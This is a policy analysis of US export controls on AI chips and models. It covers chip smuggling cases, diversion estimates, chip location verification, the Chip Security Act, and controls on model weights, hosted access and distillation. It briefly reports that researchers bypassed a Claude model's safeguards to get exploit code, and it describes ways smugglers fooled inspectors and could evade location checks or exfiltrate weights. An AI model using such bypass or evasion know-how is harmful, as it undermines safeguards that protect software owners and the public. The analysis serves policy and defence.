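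The disputed ivory sale of 2008 is weak evidence on whether licensed chip sales would encourage smuggling. The ivory came from a fixed stock of old tusks, while Nvidia can keep making chips. Carvers could hide poached ivory among legal carvings because the two looked alike, but a chip has a model and serial number, and a buyer in China usually has no need to disguise a smuggled one anyway. Speculators could keep ivory for decades in the hope that its price would rise. Chips lose value as faster models appear, so hoarding them makes little sense unless the owner expects to need them soon. Legal sales may also have reduced the stigma of buying ivory, but there is little stigma in buying an H200 to begin with.

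### What China buys, makes and rents

China's policy weakens the argument that licensed sales would keep it dependent on American chips. The government discouraged H20 purchases in 2025 and required import licences for the H200 in 2026. James reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. The Chinese government seems to have wanted its companies to have the computing power without relying on imported chips at home.

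Chinese companies apparently wanted more. Even if sellers inflated their applications, or more than one applied to supply the same customer, 3.4 million chips is a very large number to request in six months. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Chinese production has grown since, but these figures suggest companies were buying domestic chips partly because they could not get enough American ones, or because their government had told them to.

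American controls probably sped up this substitution without starting it. China was already spending heavily on its chip industry in the 2010s. The controls gave companies that had preferred Nvidia a reason to buy from Huawei, and Huawei gained money and experience from the new customers. In the wildlife trade, a substitute is often welcome if farmers can produce it without harming wild animals, but a good Chinese chip defeats the purpose of the American controls. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay such a chip, and they matter more as Chinese designers improve.

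Rented computing weakens both arguments. A ban on exports to China has less effect if Chinese developers can train their models in Malaysia, and licensed sales create less dependence if developers can rent American chips while Huawei catches up. Renting does have one advantage over selling for the United States, because a data centre can cut off a customer, whereas Nvidia can't take back a chip it has shipped to Shenzhen.

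The evidence favours a ban over licences on the scale that BIS approved. The H20 and H200 sales did not stop China from promoting its own chips, so they created little of the dependence that Huang hoped for. BIS also approved 879,000 chips, almost three times Epoch AI's estimate of the number diverted or missing up to the end of 2025. But the Chinese government's limits and a slow start to deliveries kept actual sales small for most of 2026. If the government relaxed those limits, American licensing decisions would matter much more.

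## AI chips, 2023 to 2026: smuggling, inspection and tracking

Most smuggled AI chips are first sold in a deal that looks lawful. The first buyer may be a reseller or a shell company, and the servers containing the chips may pass through several countries before they reach China. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes this route in four American criminal cases since 2025.

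Some final buyers want only a few chips. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $30,000 each. The largest alleged schemes involve tens of thousands of chips.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun with conspiring to send Super Micro's servers to China without a licence. Liaw was a co-founder and board member of the company, Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

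The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. In the alleged scheme, they told executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and false documents named the company as the final user. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

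The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. Super Micro's auditors visited in August 2025. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies before a later Commerce Department inspection.

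Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has moved to March 2027 (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. They did not charge Super Micro itself (CRN, *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that Liaw took part.

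### Megaspeed's missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for smuggling, is weaker. Megaspeed bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. It rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal at the time. It is unclear whether Megaspeed also sent some of the chips to China.

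In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to count Megaspeed's chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it had found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling.

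Nvidia's later count may be right, but it doesn't explain why a company that rents out computing power would leave chips in a warehouse, where they earn nothing and lose value. After the Super Micro case, a count of boxes or serial numbers is also weak evidence unless the inspectors checked that the servers were real.

Nvidia changed its position on chip smuggling during 2026. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. On 30 November 2026 the company announced larger export-control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)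 describes this as his first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken the chips to China.

Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Both statements could be true, because smugglers can deceive a seller that follows the rules. Hendrix records that senators also asked about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The relationship does not show that Nvidia miscounted Megaspeed's chips, but it is a good reason for an independent recount.

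### Two routes to a total

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April, gives a median estimate of a total of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Epoch AI estimated this figure by two methods. One starts with chips leaving the legal trade. Researchers listed alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, involving almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total, and reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. They then increased it to allow for undiscovered schemes. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000.

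The other estimate starts with the sellers in China. Journalists have counted roughly 70 to 100 distributors and online shops offering restricted chips. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, about 200 to 12,000 chips, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is about 700,000 chips.

The undiscovered schemes make the biggest difference to the first route. Epoch AI assumes that 25 per cent of smuggling comes to light, with a 90 per cent range of 10 to 80 per cent (a note in the same report gives 10 to 60). Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really did reach China:

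| Share of smuggling that comes to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 187,500 |

The 25 per cent figure draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI expects it to be higher than for some other kinds of smuggling, since catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals.

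The combined median is closer to the sellers' figure even though Epoch AI gave that route less weight. Both routes allow for a small chance of a very large total, and averaging them raises the median.

Two earlier estimates are of similar size, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the three estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, extended that estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about sellers from the think tank. If the think tank misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates may share the error.

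The known cases have also grown since April. Grunewald cites a report that a network of Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. The allegation comes from two unnamed people, and some of the chips may already be in Epoch AI's list, but the report makes the lower end of the range look less likely.

### Server records from Malaysia and China

Customs records give a separate check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz (Epoch AI, 17 September 2026), reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

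The gap fits smuggling because China, the importer, reported more than Malaysia, the exporter. An exporter has to deceive Malaysian customs officers, who might stop the shipment, but has less reason to lie to Chinese ones, because receiving the chips is legal in China. Researchers who compare CITES records look for the same pattern.

The innocent explanations for gaps in wildlife records apply here too. If servers travel from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia might record Hong Kong as the destination while China records Malaysia as the source. Some of the servers may also contain no restricted chips.

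Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggling, it would account for only about a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate. At $450,000 for a server with eight B200s, that money would buy about 57,000 chips, equivalent to about 130,000 H100s by processing score. The rest of the estimated total would have to come through other countries or under false descriptions on both sides.

### What a smuggler stands to gain

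In one of the cases that Epoch AI lists, a trader bought about 2,000 chips for $50 million and resold them for $103 million. Ignoring other costs, the profit was $53 million. If the trader risked losing only the goods, the break-even chance of capture was

53 ÷ (53 + 50) ≈ 51%

A further penalty of $100 million would have lowered it to

53 ÷ (53 + 50 + 100) ≈ 26%

Some margins are smaller. In another case, 4,800 chips cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. If seizure of the chips were the only penalty, that deal would break even at a 22 per cent chance of seizure.

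The break-even percentages assume that officers seize the chips before the smuggler is paid, whereas Epoch AI counts any scheme that eventually comes to light, so its 25 per cent is not directly comparable. With a 25 per cent chance of seizure and a $100 million penalty, the first trader's expected gain is about $2 million. If investigators discover the deal only after the sale, with the same chance and penalty, the expected gain is $28 million.

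A court can remove that difference by also confiscating the $103 million from the sale, which leaves the trader no better off than if officers had seized the chips. But the chips are still in China, so a late conviction helps enforce the controls only by deterring other smugglers.

Prosecution may not deter people whom American courts can't reach. The export conspiracy charge in the Super Micro case carries up to 20 years in prison, which should worry an executive in California much more than a broker in Shenzhen who never travels abroad.

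### What BIS can inspect

BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing records, intelligence reports, industry tips and admissions by companies. It also sends officers to check sites abroad. Jacob Feldgoise, the Georgetown researcher, told Tavenner that these methods catch smugglers but that BIS cannot stop every shipment. He sees its task as finding and breaking up the large smuggling rings.

Even that is difficult with BIS's present resources. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls them "extremely constrained". BIS did put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company long before the public heard of the case. But in the Megaspeed audit Nvidia counted the chips, which shows how much the government relies on the seller.

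A few inspectors can still be effective if they choose which servers to check and look inside them. An inspector who only reads the serial numbers on the boxes could miss every dummy server. If half the servers in a warehouse are dummies and an inspector opens ten at random, the chance that all ten are real is about 1 in 1,000. If only 5 per cent are dummies, an inspector who opens 30 has about a one in five chance of finding none.

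The visit also has to be unannounced, because an owner with a week's notice can borrow real servers or, as in the Super Micro case, prepare fake ones.

### Timing a signal

BIS could use location verification, which checks where a chip is after its sale, to decide where to send its inspectors. The leading method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, concludes that this method is feasible and fairly cheap to add to chips through software alone.

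A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance is

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100 × t

where d is in kilometres and t is the total time in milliseconds.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and one of them responds to a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds. If the signal travels by fibre, the chip can be no more than 300 kilometres from the server. A signal travels about 50% faster through the air, so a cautious inspector might allow 450 kilometres. Both limits rule out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to respond by fibre.

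A smuggler can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip seem further away than it is. But the reply can't travel faster than light, so the chip can't seem closer unless someone has stolen its key. This makes the method harder to fool than GPS, whose signals a smuggler can fake.

A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because a 30-millisecond delay could mean that the chip is in Shenzhen or that it is in Johor on a congested network. The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a chip that replies to a server there in 2 milliseconds could be in either country.

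The easiest way to avoid the location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. This hides where the chip is, but the lack of a response can still be detected. Honest owners may also have chips that don't respond, because of faults or because they keep sensitive machines offline. But if every chip that one small company bought stops responding, BIS has a good reason to visit.

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with the alternatives in 2026. They looked at physical inspections, inspections by video or post, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. They argued that a good method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria.

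They then simulated more than ten million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing. This is a strong result for signal timing, though a simulation can only cover the problems its designers thought of. CSET also warns that signal timing has serious limitations and recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up suspicious results.

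### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require checks of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Under the bill's main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered chip exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable with techniques that are feasible on the day the law is enacted.

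The Act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The department could require signal timing, but it could also accept periodic inspections or statements from the companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A rule that accepted a buyer's word would add little to the existing one, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly produced many false statements.

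In early December the Act was not yet law, but senators were considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a set of chip bills that committee members want in the package (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

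The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposes the Act and in March 2026 called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. CSET and IAPS both think signal timing can work, so doubts about feasibility now seem a weak reason to reject the Act.

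Another objection to tracking is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and tracking also does nothing about rented computing, which BIS has to control through its November 2026 rule. But knowing that the chip is in Singapore would still help.

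Some critics worry about surveillance and compare the Act to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety group that supports the Act, replies that companies would hold the location data and report to the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. A signal-timing check also doesn't need to read anything the chip is working on. However, leaving the location data with companies again makes the seller responsible for finding evidence against its own customers.

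CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign buyers would still trust American technology and whether technical checks can replace enforcement by people. Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman, wants a defence bill without measures he thinks would harm the AI chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). GeoComply, one of the supporters, also has a financial interest because it sells location-checking technology.

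Rehman supports the aim but thinks the Act is too weak. She points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, and that the deadlines are longer than in the 2025 version. The requirement also comes too late for chips already in China. If Congress passed the Act in December 2026 and the Commerce Department used the full year, smugglers could move chips without any new mechanism until December 2027.

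### Tags, power stations and transit countries

The secret key in a chip does the same job as the numbered tag on a crocodile skin, which lets officials match each skin to a permit. Stickers on a server box are much poorer tags because smugglers can remove them with a hair dryer. A key is harder to move because it is inside the processor, and removing it should destroy the chip or at least leave it unable to pass the check.

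American officials have also secretly put tracking devices in some shipments at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. The devices can lead investigators to a warehouse or a broker, but a device in the packaging stops being useful once someone repacks the servers.

Wildlife investigators caught implausible gecko farms by calculating how many cages they would need. The equivalent for a data centre is electricity. Grunewald cites a report that a Bangkok firm called OBON received the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Super Micro case. At $300,000 each, that would be about 8,300 servers. If each used 14 kilowatts, they would need

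8,300 × 14 ≈ 116,000 kilowatts, or 116 megawatts

before any cooling. All the data centres in Thailand together have a capacity of only a few hundred megawatts. A little-known firm would have needed a large share of it, and somebody could have asked where its servers were plugged in before shipping them.

Checking a data centre's capacity is easier than counting geckos, because a data centre needs a building, a grid connection and cooling equipment, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses. But the check catches only buyers who order more chips than they could run. Megaspeed had real data centres and customers, so an inspector would have had to compare its capacity with every order it placed.

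AI chips are harder for customs officers to recognize than large animals, because a server with restricted chips looks much like one without them from the outside. Easy recognition may be one reason why CITES listings helped large animals even where enforcement was weak. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 AI servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars).

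Malaysia could seize them under a rule it introduced in July 2025, which requires a permit to export American AI chips or send them through the country (Free Malaysia Today's *US senator urges help for Malaysia to curb chip smuggling* (2025)). In October 2026 its officers intercepted another shipment, worth $12.2 million and declared as electrical parts (Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026)).

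The two seizures were together worth about $25 million, less than 2 per cent of the average yearly gap in the server records. They took place in a later year than the records cover, and smuggling through Malaysia may have fallen by then. But smuggling would remain very profitable if authorities seized only around 2 per cent of the goods.

Malaysia has a stronger reason to help than most transit countries in the wildlife trade. A port that ivory passes through gains little by searching for it, but Malaysia wants chips for its own data centres. The United States can refuse to supply them, much as CITES members can suspend trade with a country that ignores the treaty. Smugglers can respond by moving to other countries, as ivory traders did in the 1980s. C4ADS identified India as a transit country, but India is not among the five countries that the November rule singled out.

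### What a few suppliers can do

Nvidia designs nearly all of the chips in these cases, and TSMC makes them. Before selling a chip, Nvidia can record its serial number, build in a cryptographic key and decide whether to accept the customer. CITES officials have never had this kind of control over wild animals. In the feather trade, egrets carried no identifying numbers, and a dealer who lost one hunter could find another.

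The customers are also fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. These companies have little reason to smuggle and much to lose. Inspectors could spend most of their time on the owners of the remaining 29 per cent, especially new companies with large orders. Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had a clear use for.

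Nvidia already visits some customers. A smuggling broker arranged one $120 million order that was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. They could also have checked whether the buyer was genuine.

Nvidia is paid for a diverted chip just as it is for any other, so smuggling adds to its sales, at least until it causes a scandal. The tanneries that buy crocodile skins, by contrast, depend on a steady legal supply, so poaching threatens their business. Huang promised better safeguards after a bad month for Nvidia, and the government should not rely on those promises alone.

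A stronger rule would deny further chips to any buyer that could not account for those it already had, through signal timing or a surprise inspection. This would have been useless against plume hunters, because milliners could buy from someone else, but a data centre that loses its supply of Nvidia chips has few good alternatives. The threat would not deter a shell company that planned to place one huge order and disappear, so Nvidia would have to send a new customer's chips in small batches and check that each batch was running before sending the next.

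## AI models, 2025 to 2026: controlling weights and access

Nvidia can number its chips and refuse to sell more to a buyer who loses track of them. The developer of an AI model cannot put similar pressure on someone who has copied the model's weights, because that person never needs to go back to the developer for another copy.

The US government has tried to control AI models in two ways. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, but the government dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026, the government restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models over the internet, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide for almost three weeks.

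### Why weights are hard to stop

Unlike an ivory trader, who has to obtain every tusk they sell, someone with one copy of a model's weights can make a thousand more at almost no cost, and each works as well as the original. The developer still has its own copy after a theft, so it may not notice.

Weights also travel quickly. A model made of 500 billion numbers, each stored in two bytes, fills one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits a second, sending it takes

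8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. A home connection of 100 megabits a second would need about 22 hours. No customs officer sees either transfer, and encryption makes the file look like any other data. A courier could also carry it through an airport on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

Seizing stolen model weights also achieves less than seizing ivory. A seized tusk doesn't reach the buyer, but police who find stolen weights on a disk can't know how many other copies exist.

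### The rule of January 2025

The Biden administration issued its rule on model weights together with its country tiers for chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) argued that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

The rule listed models by the amount of calculation used to train them. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, a guide by the law firm Faegre Drinker. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran at 40 per cent of that speed, they would reach the threshold in about a month.

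Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the rule did not control open-weight models. A company could therefore need a licence to send secret weights to one customer in India, but not to publish similar weights to the whole world. The exemption made some sense, because a licence for a file that everyone already has would be pointless, but it meant that the rule did not restrict open publication, which spreads a model most widely.

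The rule's controls on closed weights extended to foreign developers. BIS (2025) claimed authority over listed weights that they produced in data centres with American-controlled chips, including versions later compressed or trained further. Companies based in close allied countries could receive listed weights without a licence almost anywhere except China and other countries under American arms embargoes, but they had to store the weights in a secure facility. A cloud company that helped train a listed model for a customer from outside the allied group was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

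On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*). The rule therefore provides no evidence on whether licences for weights would have worked.

### How better algorithms date a threshold

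The advantage of a threshold based on training compute is that a developer can work out beforehand whether a model will exceed it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The 2025 rule would not have covered those models if it had still been in force.

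Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability each year to a third of the previous year's level. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by January 2027.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for American regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the threshold might affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A lower threshold would cover a larger number of capable models for a while, along with some that pose little danger, and would then need changing again.

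One alternative is to measure what a model has learned. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Regulators could test those abilities directly, but only once the model exists and someone could already steal it.

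### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners to help them defend their software.

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being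 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Although the letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, Anthropic shut them off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in its tests. Anthropic had a stake in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting its position.

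On 26 June Lutnick allowed named organisations to use Mythos without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both Mythos and Fable, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, and the public regained access to Fable on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained an extra filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. The company had promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious flaws in its safeguards, and computing power for tests.

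Nationality was a poor test for the danger that seems to have prompted the order, because an American criminal could have used the Amazon technique as easily as a Russian officer. The new filter addressed the technique regardless of who used it.

### Is an answer an export?

Lawyers also questioned whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model's technology.

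Past practice supports the critics. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the underlying technology. Congress has also been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

The government could reply that a model's answers can reveal a great deal, because a rival can use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough work, yet American rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

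A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never settle the question. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would let the government examine powerful models before release. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

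OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, but at the government's request it first gave access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not believe this should become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

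The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank opposes the administration politically, but the timing supports its point. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government showed what it could do to a competitor.

Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with other governments. CITES members can read their listing criteria, although they argue over them.

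### Wildlife-style controls on models

A model's abilities can reach new people when someone steals the weights, when the developer publishes them, when a customer uses the model on the developer's computers (hosted access), or when a rival distils it. The parts of a wildlife control would mean something different in each case:

| | Theft | Open release | Hosted access | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
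| Listing | Models that need the strongest security | Models that nobody may publish | Models with restricted users | The copy is a new model that may not be on the list |
| Permit | Thieves don't apply | One permit covers every later user | Approved customers, whom the developer can cut off | Buyers hide their purpose |
| Border check | Limits on data leaving the developer's computers | None after publication | Checks on identity and payment | Searches for linked accounts |
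| Laundering | Retrain the stolen model and rename it | Rarely needed, because downloading is legal | Resell an approved customer's access | Claim to have trained the model independently |
| Demand | Falls if a legal model is nearly as good | Moves to foreign models if domestic ones disappear | Moves to other models if the developer refuses access | Lasts as long as the original is better |

### Permits for users

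Hosted access is the easiest of these to control. The developer keeps the weights, and it can record what customers do and cut off a customer within minutes. It can also repair a safeguard for every user at once, as Anthropic did in June.

Permits make most sense for the few customers who need a model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic has already done something similar, giving Mythos to selected defenders and a more restricted version to everyone else. Checking a few hundred organisations is feasible, but checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people would be slow and intrusive.

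An approved customer can still pass the model's answers to someone else, much as a reseller can divert chips. The developer may notice a small company suddenly asking a hundred times as many questions, but probably not an employee copying out one useful answer.

### Guarding the file

The connection between the developer's computers and the internet is the closest thing to a border post for weights. A server that answers questions only needs to send out text. If its outgoing connection is limited to 100 kilobytes a second, which is still thousands of words, a thief would need about 116 days to send out a terabyte of weights.

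That limit is weakened by the number of such servers a large developer runs. A thief who controlled 100 of them could take a different part of the file from each and finish in just over a day. An employee with access to the storage system could bypass the servers. Developers also need to keep few copies, encrypt them and require more than one person to approve a transfer.

A developer has a stronger reason to prevent theft than Nvidia has to prevent smuggling, because a developer whose weights leak loses much of what it spent on training. It may still spend too little on security, because others would suffer some of the harm if a thief used the model to attack hospitals or power stations. This is a good argument for government security standards. The storage requirements in the 2025 rule were a start, but they applied to weights sent abroad, and most of the weights worth stealing are in the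 United States.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's answers to a huge number of questions, so it doesn't require stealing the weights. Each exchange looks like ordinary business, and the developer itself supplies the answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In a memo to Congress the same month, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and outsiders can't check the account records.

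Anthropic's figures show why distillation is hard to spot. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a month. A limit on each account would have annoyed real customers without stopping the copying. The developer has to look for linked accounts, such as those that share a payment method or ask similar questions in the same pattern.

Licensed sales would not remove the demand for distillation, because a rival that wants to build its own model won't be satisfied with buying answers. But distillation is only part of building a model, and the rival still needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it.

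### Tests of a model's origin

Someone who steals weights can train them a little further and release the result under a new name. If the victim can get the new weights, it has a good chance of proving the theft. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should not match in detail, while further training usually leaves much of the original pattern in place. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair that had not been trained independently. A thief can avoid this comparison by keeping the weights private and selling only the model's answers.

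A model's behaviour can also reveal its origin. In 2024 a small American team released Llama3-V, which turned out to be closely based on MiniCPM, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The Chinese developers had trained MiniCPM to read ancient characters on bamboo slips, using unpublished scans. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made the same mistakes. The American team apologised and withdrew the model.

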